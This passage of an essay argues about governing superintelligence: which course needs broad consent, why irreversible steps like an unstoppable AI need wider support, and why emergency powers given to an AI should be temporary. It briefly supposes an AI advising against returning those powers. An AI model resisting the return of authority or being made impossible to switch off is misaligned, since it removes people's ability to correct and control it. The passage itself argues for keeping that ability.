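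However, requiring near-unanimity favours whatever happens if nobody agrees, and at present that is a race in which a few companies build superintelligence without asking anyone. The requirement should therefore apply to whichever course people could not reverse, even if it is the one already under way. A five-year pause might then need only an ordinary majority in the countries concerned. Building a system that no one could switch off would need far broader support, including from people outside those countries. A pause is not perfectly reversible either, because some people who might have been saved will die during it. Their deaths count against a long pause, but the survivors could still end it.

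A permanent handover would probably never get such broad support. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years may find that intolerable, since there may be no time to seek agreement. But an emergency justifies only temporary powers. The Roman republic gave its dictators almost unlimited authority, normally for no more than six months, and it collapsed soon after Julius Caesar took the office for life. People who gave an AI such powers would need a way to take them back when the term ended, even if the AI advised against it.
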